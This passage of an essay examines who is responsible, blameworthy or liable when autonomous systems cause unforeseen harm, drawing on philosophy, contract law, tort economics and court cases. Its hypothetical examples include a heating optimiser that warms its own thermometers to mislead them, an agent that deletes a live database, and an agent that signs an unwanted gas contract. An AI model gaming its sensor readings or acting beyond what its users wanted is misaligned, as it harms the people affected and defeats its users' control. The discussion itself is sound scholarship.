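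Sparrow thinks the programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the people who send it into battle are responsible instead. He thinks that the more a machine learns from experience, the less its choices can be attributed to its programmers. He compares them to parents whose children have left home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because she accepts a risk when she sends the aircraft out, just as she accepts that an artillery shell may land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees as long as the weapon is merely unpredictable. But if it really chooses its own targets, her orders influence its actions but don't determine them, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders can't fully control them because they make their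 own decisions, but who are too young to be blamed. He also rules out holding the machine responsible, because nobody could punish it.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. In his view, fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and a commander who sends out these weapons must either break that rule or risk an unfair punishment. No comparable rule applies to heating a building. People accept central heating although pipes sometimes burst when nobody is at fault, so a critic of heating optimisers would need some other reason to object to a flood that nobody is to blame for.

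His case against blaming the officer also depends on how much the machine chooses for itself. A program that ranks schedules by cost is closer to the artillery shell than to the child soldier, so on his account its user would remain responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, disputes his conclusion even for weapons, arguing that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among its members. A manager and a maker have no chain of command between them, only a contract that may not cover frost.

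### Porter on unforeseen harms

Before she was first author on *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Zoë Porter wrote a doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021). It defends what she calls the Standard View, that humans bear all the moral responsibility for harms these systems cause. She chooses the cases hardest for this view, in which the people involved sincerely didn't foresee the harm, weren't negligent, and would have tried to prevent it if they had known.

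In one of Porter's cases, a care home uses a robot to help residents stand up. A resident signals what he wants in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders. In another, a missile destroys a weapons factory as planned, but the debris contaminates a village's only drinking water. The robot's behaviour was unexpected, whereas the missile worked as expected but had an unexpected result. Porter distinguishes four such routes to harm. The heating examples in this report are additions to her cases.

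| System's behaviour | Harm | Typical cause | Heating example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Foreseen | Accepted risk, or negligence | The manager knows about the 4% and sets no minimum |
| Foreseen | Unforeseen | Honest mistake or genuine accident | Cool flats are expected, but a former tenant secretly moved a pipe to an outside wall |
| Unforeseen | Foreseen | New route to a familiar harm | A strange schedule brings the complaints the manager had allowed for |
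| Unforeseen | Unforeseen | Unexpected interactions or an undetected error | Bursts of heat mislead the thermometers and a pipe freezes |

Porter counts a harm as foreseen if it falls within a known and accepted risk, even if nobody wanted it. She puts harms caused by negligence in the same group. The original flood therefore belongs there if the manager should have asked an engineer, whatever the manager had in mind.

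She finds the second premise of the gap argument true in some cases. In her view, one way people control an outcome is by having it respond to their reasons. A harm caused by an honest design mistake still reflects somebody's reasoning, however faulty, but the robot's reaction to the lawnmower did not. People can sometimes also control a system by stepping in to stop it, but they often lack the understanding or time to do so.

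Ignorance normally excuses people, but Porter accepts two familiar exceptions, for ignorance that comes from negligence and ignorance the person is responsible for. A drunk driver who hits a child may hardly know what he is doing, but we trace his responsibility to his decision to drink and then drive. Porter argues that people who delegate to an autonomous system are in a similar position because they choose to give up control and knowledge of how it will carry out the task, so their later ignorance doesn't excuse them from having to answer for the outcome.

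A person isn't answerable for everything that follows from something they start. Someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. But Porter argues that delegators also authorise a substitute to act for them, which makes the results as attributable to them as if they had acted themselves. The delegators include the user, the regulators who approve the system, and the developers who set its limits and judge it ready. To keep the group manageable, she counts only those who make the final decisions at each level. This excludes a researcher whose discovery ended up in the product. It also excludes the maker as a company, because Porter thinks only the people in it can understand what they are doing.

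For Porter, a good justification removes the blame but not the duty to answer: "gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility". She requires delegators to have taken proper care, considered who would bear the risk and who would benefit, and delegated for a purpose good enough to justify imposing the risk. If someone sends for her self-driving car to take her shopping because she enjoys using it, and it injures a child, she is partly to blame even if she did nothing careless. She may not be to blame if she chose the car because it was safer or polluted less.

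The careful manager can meet the first two demands, but she bought the optimiser to save money. Porter says that imposing risks on others for one's own gain shows too little regard for them, so on this test the manager would be to blame for the flood. That seems too harsh, because as far as anyone could tell, she had cut the neighbour's risk from 1% under the caretaker to 0.5%. If she had kept the caretaker and a pipe had frozen despite his best efforts, hardly anyone would have blamed her. Porter lists safety among the good purposes, so she could count the lower risk as a justification, but only if the manager delegated for that reason. A manager who cared only about the bill would still be to blame for the flood, even though she had reduced the neighbour's risk.

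Porter defends her strictness partly by arguing that every copy of a system may fail in the same way. A caretaker's bad habit affects one building, while a product that distorts its thermometer readings could flood hundreds of flats in the same cold week. This is a good reason to demand more of developers and regulators, who decide for all the buildings at once, but a weaker reason to demand more of a manager who decides for one.

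### When the earlier choice was reasonable

Tracing gives good grounds for blaming the original manager, who chose to go ahead without checking. Even Matthias allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system if it didn't warn buyers properly. But blame can only pass from an earlier choice to a later harm if there was something wrong with the earlier choice, as there was with the drunk driver's decision to drive. The careful manager took advice and followed it, and every alternative she knew of appeared to make a flood more likely, so the formula for blameworthiness gives her a degree of 0. Unless we adopt Porter's stricter test, tracing leaves her answerable to the neighbour but not to blame.

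Another reply is that harms with nobody to blame are nothing new. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. *Responsibility gaps and technology* likewise attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. In 2021 the philosopher Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates any special responsibility gap, arguing that people already hold each other responsible in several ways and can adapt these to new cases.

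This reply works well for the careful manager's flood. Over a thousand winters, the caretaker would have about ten floods and an optimiser with a minimum temperature about five. If carelessness explains four of the caretaker's floods, the other six are blameless. Even if nobody is to blame for any of the optimiser's five, that is still one fewer blameless flood. But a neighbour who suffers a flood would be less likely to find anyone to blame for it. The comparison also relies on the engineers' figure, which left out the trick with the thermometers. If surprises of that kind add more than one flood in a thousand winters, there would be more blameless floods with the optimiser than with the caretaker.

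Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that we need to worry about responsibility gaps, even if autonomous systems do create them. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that this is like speaking of calamities that don't bother anyone. They disagree partly about what "gap" means. If a gap is the absence of something that ought to be there, nobody can be indifferent to one, but then a blameless accident need not count as a gap. In the careful manager's case, the neighbour is owed an explanation and perhaps money, but if nobody did anything wrong, it is hard to see why he should also have someone to blame.

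People might also fill a responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if that agreement is her only connection to their actions. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener asks whether a person can take responsibility simply by saying so, much as people give permission by consenting. He thinks she can make herself answerable in this way, even after the harm has occurred, but not liable to blame.

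Kiener's distinction applies to the flood. The careful manager could tell the neighbour beforehand that she will answer for anything the optimiser does to his flat, and she could also promise to pay for any damage. Both commitments would hold even though her choice was reasonable, because neither requires her to have done anything wrong. But she wouldn't come to deserve blame by making them, just as a father who takes the blame for a window his daughter broke doesn't come to deserve it. Such commitments also help the neighbour only if somebody volunteers to make them, whereas legal rules that treat the system's actions as the user's apply whether or not the user is willing.

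The philosopher John Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He thinks that handing machines tragic choices, where every option is regrettable, can spare people a heavy burden. A fuel shortage that left enough gas for only half the flats might be such a case. The manager did not face a tragic choice, since she could have protected everyone for £200. Neither did the careful manager, because no one knew that the empty flats were in danger.

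### The machine as the one responsible

If the optimiser could deserve blame, there would be no responsibility gap. Sparrow argues that it can't, because anyone who is morally responsible must be capable of being punished, and punishment must cause suffering. We could stop a robot's wages, restrain it or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. We would also have to feel that we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He thinks a weapon that met these conditions would be a moral person, so losing one would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to fight.

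Porter doubts that a responsible agent must be able to suffer, because the question of whether someone is responsible comes before the question of punishment. She thinks a responsible agent must at least be able to act for moral reasons. A mosquito pursues a goal and can give a sleeping person malaria, but it doesn't act for or against moral reasons, so she argues that any definition that makes it a moral agent must be wrong. The heating optimiser doesn't meet her requirement either, because it responds to the price of gas and not to moral reasons.

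Porter does not rule out that later systems might learn to take other people's needs into account, and might then bear a small share of the responsibility. The people who sent them would still be responsible too. Similarly, when a lawyer evicts a poor tenant for a client, both can be to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the objection that nobody would be a suitable subject for punishment. Most philosophers still reject blaming present systems. Blaming them is also risky in practice, because a company that could pass the blame to its software would have less reason to examine its own decisions. Porter cites earlier work that calls this "agency laundering".

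### Agents with goals in words

Matthias and Sparrow wrote before anyone could tell a software agent to "get the heating bill down" and leave it to work out the steps. Besides setting valves, an agent with access to email might move the building to a cheaper gas contract that lets the supplier interrupt deliveries when demand is high, which could stop the boiler during a frost.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that automated agents make it harder to find anyone responsible, because many people contribute to what an agent does, it acts faster than anyone can intervene, and existing legal and ethical rules assume that humans make decisions one after another. But they object to attributing a failure to the system's "autonomy". Engineers use that word for a system that runs without constant prompting, while philosophers use it for the capacity to govern oneself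 by moral principles. Confusing the two meanings hides the choices people made. If an agent deletes a company's live database, for example, people trained it, approved its use and gave it permission to delete things.

These choices are where to look for an explanation. In the gas contract case, the neighbour could ask why the agent was able to sign contracts. But a person can choose an agent's permissions without being able to foresee how it will use them, so Medsker and Virmani's point supports a conclusion about who should answer more strongly than one about who is to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual idea of a gap too crude, and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful here because the two problems have different remedies. The manager could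 have limited the agent's control by requiring her approval for contracts, even if she had no idea what it might sign.

Stating goals in words probably narrows the responsibility gap when the person delegating is careless. The original manager would have had to find an engineer to learn about frozen pipes. A manager whose agent runs on a language model can ask it what might go wrong, and the answer will very likely include frozen pipes. Asking takes almost no effort, so failing to ask is harder to excuse.

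The responsibility gap may widen for people who delegate carefully. If a manager tells a caretaker to "get the bill down" and he lets the pipes freeze, she can say she obviously didn't mean that, and he takes part of the blame. When an automated agent seems to understand ordinary speech, she has good reason to assume that it will also understand what she means. If it has always kept some heat on in winter and one night doesn't, her excuse may be as good as it was with the caretaker, but the agent can't take the blame he would have taken.

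## The view that the delegator answers for the result even if it was unexpected

If the careful manager's winter had gone well, she would have kept the savings, even if she couldn't have predicted the schedule that produced them. In "Responsibility and Luck" (1988), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré compared acting in an uncertain world to betting. He thought that people who profit from good luck should also answer for the results of bad luck, even if they bet sensibly and the outcome surprised them. He called this outcome responsibility. Someone can be responsible in this sense without being at fault or to blame.

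### Winnings and losses

Honoré thought that holding people to their bets was fair if three conditions were met. The practice has to treat everyone alike, so that people get credit for their successes on the same terms as they answer for their failures. It can apply only to people with a basic ability to choose and act sensibly, which leaves out small children. And over time it has to benefit the person it applies to, which he believed it does for almost everyone with that ability, since most of what people try to do succeeds. He also thought that if we disowned every result we didn't fully control, we could claim few achievements and would have little left to call a character or a life history.

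On the engineers' figures, a manager who sets no minimum temperature has one flood every 25 winters on average. She saves £51,250 over that time, leaving her £31,250 ahead after she pays for the neighbour's £20,000 of damage. With a minimum, she would be £43,750 ahead. A flood in the first winter would cost her almost ten years' savings, but she can insure against that. The comparison with betting also fits her better than it fits most people, who have to bet because nobody can avoid acting altogether. She could have refused the bet by keeping the caretaker.

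Honoré thought the law should make someone pay only if, besides outcome responsibility, there was either fault or an activity that carries a special risk of harm, such as storing explosives. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* similarly treats the duty to compensate as a further moral question. The careful manager had halved the neighbour's risk, as far as anyone could tell, so running her optimiser was hardly especially dangerous. On Honoré's view she still answers for the flood, but whether she should pay £20,000 depends partly on how often optimisers produce surprises like the one with the thermometers.

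*Brute Luck and Responsibility* also limits responsibility to the foreseeable effects of a person's choices, so the careful manager would not be responsible if nobody could have foreseen the flood. In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Adams (2014) addresses the same worry, that people should answer only for their efforts because an accident can always frustrate them. Adams still defends responsibility for bad outcomes, but sets good outcomes aside. Honoré could not do that, because he argues that benefiting from good outcomes is what makes it fair to hold people responsible for bad ones.

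That makes his argument weakest for people who have no winnings. Someone clumsy or slow to learn may have the basic ability Honoré required and still fail more often than she succeeds. Negligence law is already hard on such people, as Honoré pointed out, because it judges them by a standard of competence they may be unable to meet. English courts, for example, expect a learner driver to drive as well as a qualified one. Honoré could reply that someone who drives badly may do well at other things, but that won't be true of everybody.

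Delegation creates another group of people who can only lose, because someone else keeps the gains. Suppose the building's owner orders the caretaker to run the optimiser and keeps all the savings. The caretaker has no stake in the bet, so by Honoré's reasoning the losses belong to the owner. His reasoning gives a less clear answer if the manager passes all the savings on to the tenants in lower rents, because the tenants would then have the winnings without having chosen the optimiser.

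Harm to strangers raises another difficulty. *Outcome Responsibility* (Zellentin, 2018) discusses it using past greenhouse gas emissions, where people blamelessly caused a problem for others who were not involved. The usual argument for making blameless people liable appeals to social practices that are supposed to benefit everyone, and that argument is hard to make to someone who gets none of the benefits. The neighbour gets no benefit from the optimiser, though his own pipes may one day flood someone else.

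This seems to mean that the bet can't be the whole justification, but that hardly helps the manager. If the neighbour gets none of her winnings, he has even less reason to bear her losses. We still need to explain why he should claim from her and not from a public fund. The legal theorist Voyiakis treats it as beyond dispute that institutions may make someone repair a loss only if the accident is connected to her agency in the appropriate way. The manager chose the objective, and the flood came from pursuing it, so she is more closely connected to the accident than most bystanders would be.

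Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, argues that strict liability can make luck matter less, although charging people for results appears to make it matter more, since a mild winter would save one manager £20,000. A company that runs thousands of buildings will have some floods every winter, so paying for them becomes a regular cost, and whether the neighbours can recover their losses no longer depends on luck. A manager with one building needs insurance to get the same effect.

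### Employers and machines

Under vicarious liability, even a careful employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. One argument for this, which resembles Honoré's, is that the employer takes the profit from the work. If a caretaker carelessly turned off the heating in the empty flats during a frost, his employer would have to pay the neighbour, however well she had chosen and trained him.

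Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a wrong that an employee has committed. A caretaker, for example, owes the neighbour a duty of care and can breach it. The doctrine doesn't cover an optimiser, because an optimiser has no legal duties and so can't commit a wrong. If the manager replaced the caretaker with a machine that left the same flats cold, the neighbour could therefore have a weaker claim, because he would have to show that the manager herself had been careless.

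Courts could avoid this by asking whether the same conduct would have been careless in a person. This test works for the original flood, because any competent caretaker would have left some heat on. It works badly for the thermometers, because no caretaker would think of heating them instead of the flats. It could also penalise a system for the occasional mistake that no human would make, even if the system caused far fewer floods overall.

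An employer generally need not pay for what an employee does on purely private business. That limit doesn't carry over well to an optimiser, because everything it does serves the objective, including things its user would have forbidden. However, people who hire an independent contractor are usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs, and a heating service that runs on the maker's own computers looks more like a contractor than an employed caretaker.

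### Automated contracts

A person can be bound by a contract without having done anything wrong, so contract law can adopt Honoré's view more easily. Suppose the manager's software agent accepted a gas contract that allows interruptions. She would have refused it, but the supplier wants to hold her to it.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly recommended UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting to all states. It is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a state enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can deny that attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

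According to the official guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. They may consider who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. These factors are close to Honoré's reasons for holding someone to a bet. The user need not have known about the individual steps, and her state of mind doesn't matter. The drafters discussed a separate rule for establishing what a user intended or knew when nobody reviewed the action, but left the question to judges.

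Article 7 attributes the action to a person instead of to the system, which the guide describes as a tool with no will of its own. Attribution does not decide what that person owes, though it will usually be the first step in any argument about liability. The manager could still rely on ordinary contract law, such as the rules on mistake, and she keeps any claim she has against the agent's maker.

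Article 8 gives some protection against surprises. It is optional, because some of the drafters thought existing law was enough. Where a state adopts it, the other party can't rely on an automated action if two things are true:

- the person to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

Both must hold, and the parties can agree to exclude the rule. The four invented orders below show how the conditions combine.

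| What the agent sends the gas supplier | Could the manager reasonably have expected it? | Should the supplier have known she didn't? | Can the supplier rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a cheap contract with interruptions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptance of an ordinary-looking contract, caused by a hidden software fault | No | No | Yes |
| A duplicate order, of a kind the maker had warned her about | Yes | Yes | Yes |
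| An order for a thousand times the gas the building can burn | No | Yes | No |

A manager does not meet the first condition just because she honestly did not expect what happened. The test is what she could reasonably have expected when the agent acted, given the type of contract and what usually happens in that trade. Information about how the system works may count against her, although the guide accepts that she might not have understood it. The rule covers systems that worked as designed as well as those that suffered a fault or interference.

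The second condition protects the supplier and leaves the delegator only narrow protection, because an optimiser's most damaging choices may look normal to the other party. The supplier has no reason to suspect that an agent asked to lower the bill has accepted interruptions by accident, so the manager is bound. Article 8 also does not apply to the flood that follows when the boiler stops, because the neighbour is not a party to the gas contract.

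### Thirteen trades in the middle of the night

The other party's knowledge is harder to determine if that party was also using software. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades in which no person on either side knew that a contract was being made.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market supplied. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin, and the existing ones ran down over six days. The exchange's software then wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether as no longer able to cover their loans, and began buying ether for them at the best price available.

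B2C2, a trading company, had software that set its prices by looking at other people's orders. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether for times when there were too few orders to look at. On 19 April the two programs made 13 trades at or just below that price, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, which would have fetched about 12 at the market rate. One of the two customers had only 13.5 bitcoins in its account. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

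Under the law of mistake, a contract can fail if one side is wrong about a basic term and the other side knows it. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face on 19 April, and argued that B2C2 would obviously have realised something had gone wrong. The majority refused, because the parties had chosen to let their programs trade without anyone checking the terms first. B2C2's program was also deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. It could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the majority examined what he had known.

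The judges considered what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Considering only what he knew when he wrote it would have protected someone who later learned of a mistake and let the software run to exploit it. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found neither the knowledge nor the intention. He had chosen the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unusual happened, and he thought such trades unlikely. He could have known of this mistake only by foreseeing "a perfect storm of events".

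The majority also held that the customers had made no mistake about the price. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. This reasoning counts against delegators, since most people whose software surprises them have made a similar assumption. The result fits Honoré's account of responsibility as a bet, because it held the customers to a loss they never expected and gave B2C2 a profit it had thought unlikely.

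Lord Mance wrote in dissent that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had given his own answer at 6.15 the next morning, in an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority considered the email too late to count. Lord Mance thought the trades should be reversible when the error was that obvious and no outsider had come to depend on them.

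The majority's method suits a program whose author typed in the price, because someone can ask him why he chose it. A system that learns to set prices may produce one its programmer never considered, and his reasons for writing the program would reveal little about an offer at that price. The trial judge foresaw this difficulty and expected the law to develop for computers that might be said to have minds of their own. But the difficulty can also arise without learning, because even a deterministic optimiser can choose a schedule nobody had thought of.

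Two parts of the judgment do transfer. Courts can still ask what a person learned after switching a system on, so a maker who hears from other customers about the trick with the thermometers and lets the product keep running can't plead ignorance. Lord Mance's test also works without a programmer, because it requires only an observer who can recognise an absurd result. The test resembles the second condition in Article 8, but the guide leaves some doubt about how that condition would apply to trades like these, because it refers to what a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. If the situation includes being asleep while the software trades, B2C2 had no reason to know anything.

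### Blaming the software in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. But the award rested on ordinary negligence, since the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

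California has enacted a similar rule. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law keeps every other defence, expressly including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets the defendant show that somebody else was at fault.

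So the careful manager could not tell a Californian court that the optimiser flooded the neighbour by itself. She could still argue that nobody could have foreseen bursts of heat beside the thermometers, or that the maker should have tested for them. This leaves much of the problem that prompted the bill unresolved. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that learning systems can act in ways neither developers nor deployers can foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability and blame. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow, and a letter in support from the University of San Diego (2025) described it as clarifying what even the bill's opponents thought the law should be. Courts may also find it hard to separate the banned defence from the permitted one about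 foreseeability, since "it acted autonomously" often means "nobody could have predicted it".

On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating false claims from its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary began with "yes" and described dishonest practices. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

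The relevant rule of German law does not require fault. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the system had composed it in its own words, and because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms. It did not accept that readers should check the links. It also reasoned that the publisher might have no remedy if Google did not answer for the statement, because the publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made it.

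The order is an interim injunction, so it told Google to stop but did not award damages. Google had also received a complaint before the case, and the court left some room for the idea that its duty to check began only then. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the company was set to appeal. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this position and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a contrary Berlin decision of 1 June on trademark and unfair competition claims. The Berlin court held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own. Google both made and used its system, so neither ruling shows whether a business that merely bought one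 would have to answer for the system's output.

### Bound but not to blame

None of these rules requires a court to blame the person it holds to a result. The customers in the *Quoine* case had done nothing wrong but were still bound by the trades. Under Article 7, the manager is a party to the gas contract whatever she knew. An injunction like the one against Google orders someone to stop, and a court can rightly issue it against a person who deserved no criticism beforehand. Enoch and Marmor, who deny that results affect blame, can therefore accept much of what Honoré wanted.

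Separating responsibility from blame also makes it easier to hold people to their contracts. If a court had to find the careful manager blameworthy before enforcing the contract, it would probably release her, and the supplier would have to investigate the state of mind behind every automated order. If responsibility doesn't require blame, the court can enforce the contract and still say that she behaved well.

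Treating the system's acts as the manager's helps the supplier more than the neighbour. If a court treats the agent's acceptance as hers, she is bound, because a contract requires nothing more from her. If it treats the optimiser's schedule as hers, the neighbour has shown only that she left the flats cold. Under the ordinary law of negligence he must still show that she was careless, and a manager who hired engineers and followed their advice has a good defence.

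## The view that the maker should pay, or that the loss should be divided

If the manager is not liable because they took care, the neighbour bears the £20,000 of damage. Economists who study accident law judge who should pay mainly by how the rule would affect what people do before the next flood. They look for the rule that would keep the combined cost of future floods and precautions lowest, and that rule often makes the maker pay.

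### Who could have avoided the flood most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the person who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The neighbour could do very little about a pipe in somebody else's building. The manager could have set a minimum temperature, but she would first have had to find out that she needed one. If inspections cost £300 each, 100,000 managers would spend £30 million to learn what the maker could have learned about its product from one study.

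Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. The idea gives no clear answer when prevention requires the maker to add the setting and the manager to switch it on.

Courts deciding whether someone was negligent often weigh costs in a different way. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

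B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm. For the minimum temperature, B is £200 and P × L is 0.035 × £20,000, or £700. Leaving it out was therefore negligent, provided the manager should have known those figures.

The formula is little help with the optimiser that warmed its own thermometers, because it requires the cost of a precaution and nobody had thought of one. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes a test that avoids this difficulty. The court decides who was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result, and makes that party pay. It doesn't have to make the comparison itself. A maker that can test its product in simulated buildings and change the software is usually better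 placed than someone who bought one copy.

### What each rule encourages

Shavell assumes that society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. In the table, the manager knows the engineers' figures, and a careless manager pays for every flood.

| Manager's choice | Lost savings | Average flood damage | Her average cost under negligence | Her average cost under strict liability |
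|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum temperature | £0 | £800 | £800 | £800 |
| Minimum temperature | £200 | £100 | £200 | £300 |

She sets the minimum under both rules, so the choice of rule makes no difference to how careful she is. If a pipe bursts anyway, the neighbour bears the £20,000 loss under negligence, and she bears it under strict liability.

The choice between strict liability and negligence affects how often people do the risky thing at all, as Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. A careful driver who never has to pay for accidents will go for a drive on a whim, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Suppose an early version of the optimiser has no minimum setting and causes £600 more damage on average than the caretaker would. If courts don't regard using it as careless, a manager who stands to save £400 will install it, leaving everyone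 £200 worse off in total. Under strict liability she would have to pay for the damage, so she would keep the caretaker.

An optimiser with a minimum temperature is safer than the caretaker, so the effect of negligence is reversed. In one building, such an optimiser might cost the manager £50 more than it saves her but reduce average flood damage from £200 to £100. Under negligence she has no reason to count that £100 reduction, so she keeps the caretaker. If she had to pay for floods whichever she used, she would switch to the optimiser. Negligence therefore leads managers to use dangerous optimisers too much and safe ones too little.

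Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply. Under negligence, as Shavell points out, a court must work out the best level of care and compare it with what the defendant did, so the standard leaves out any care the court can't observe. A court can read a minimum temperature from the settings, but it would struggle to measure how hard the manager thought about the wording of her objective, or how many unusual winters the maker simulated. Those efforts matter a great deal with an optimiser, and someone who pays for every flood has a reason to make them whether or not a court could check.

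### When only the maker knows the risk

The reasoning so far assumes that the manager knew about the 4%. If only the maker knows, making the manager pay won't prevent the flood, because she can't respond to a danger she doesn't know about. The maker might warn her, but a warning could reduce its sales.

Suppose instead that the maker has to pay for the damage. Making the minimum temperature the default would cut its average payments by £700 per building. Each customer would save £200 less, so the maker might have to lower its price by about £200, but it would still gain £500. It would add the remaining £100 of average damage to the price, so a manager deciding whether to buy would take the risk into account even without knowing about it.

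Shavell illustrates this with taxis and restaurants. If taxi firms pay for injuries to pedestrians, fares rise and people take fewer rides. Diners who underestimate the risk of food poisoning eat out too often when they bear the losses themselves, but if restaurants compensate them, meal prices reflect the risk and their mistake no longer matters. He adds that this works only for harm that money can fully compensate.

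The maker's advantage disappears when the user knows as much as it does. According to an article in Lawfare, developers are best placed to find and fix defects in opaque systems, but it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable when a doctor uses an AI tool fully aware of its error rate. The same applies to a manager who reads a clear warning about frost and switches off the minimum.

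### One gamble or four thousand floods

The manager faces a 4% risk that her neighbour's flat will flood this winter, and she can't predict whether it will. A maker with 100,000 such buildings can expect about 4,000 floods. If the floods are independent, there is about a 95% chance that the total will be within about 120 of that figure.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that this difference in scale affects how the system ought to behave. It is often unclear whether an artificial agent decides on behalf of its user or of those who control many copies at once, such as designers and regulators, a difficulty she calls the "moral proxy problem". In one of her examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma thinks that is neither irrational nor immoral. But for a designer settling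 a hundred such cases at once, playing safe looks unreasonable, because it would save 100 people, while gambling would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Something similar can happen with floods. Suppose a device costing £1,000 a year would eliminate the 4% risk in a building without a minimum temperature. A cautious manager who would have to pay for a flood might well buy it, even though her average loss is £800. Across 100,000 buildings the devices would cost £100 million and prevent £80 million of damage, so the maker would leave them out.

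Systems that maximise the average value of an objective reflect the maker's attitude to risk, and Thoma observes that designers have rarely questioned this. A system that served the user would need to allow for caution, perhaps through a setting. But if every rescue centre chose caution, more people would almost certainly die overall. Insurance removes most of the conflict when only money is at stake, because a manager can pay a fixed premium and let the optimiser maximise the average. This is not possible when lives are at stake. Neither approach seems to consider the attitude of the neighbour who lives under the pipe, which is perhaps a gap in the argument.

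Thoma thinks the problem also counts against the popular view that designers and users share responsibility. It seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a gamble that makes sense only across thousands of cases, or a designer responsible for the total harm caused by caution that users wanted. This is a good reason not to divide blame automatically, but a weaker one not to divide the cost, since two firms can split £20,000 without agreeing about risk.

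The maker can also see the distribution of outcomes across many buildings, which a single manager can't. About two-thirds of managers with a 4% yearly risk would go ten winters without a flood, and could easily conclude that there was no danger. With records from 100,000 independent buildings, the maker could estimate the rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point after one winter. The maker could therefore know the 4% risk as an ordinary business statistic, even if no manager had it in mind.

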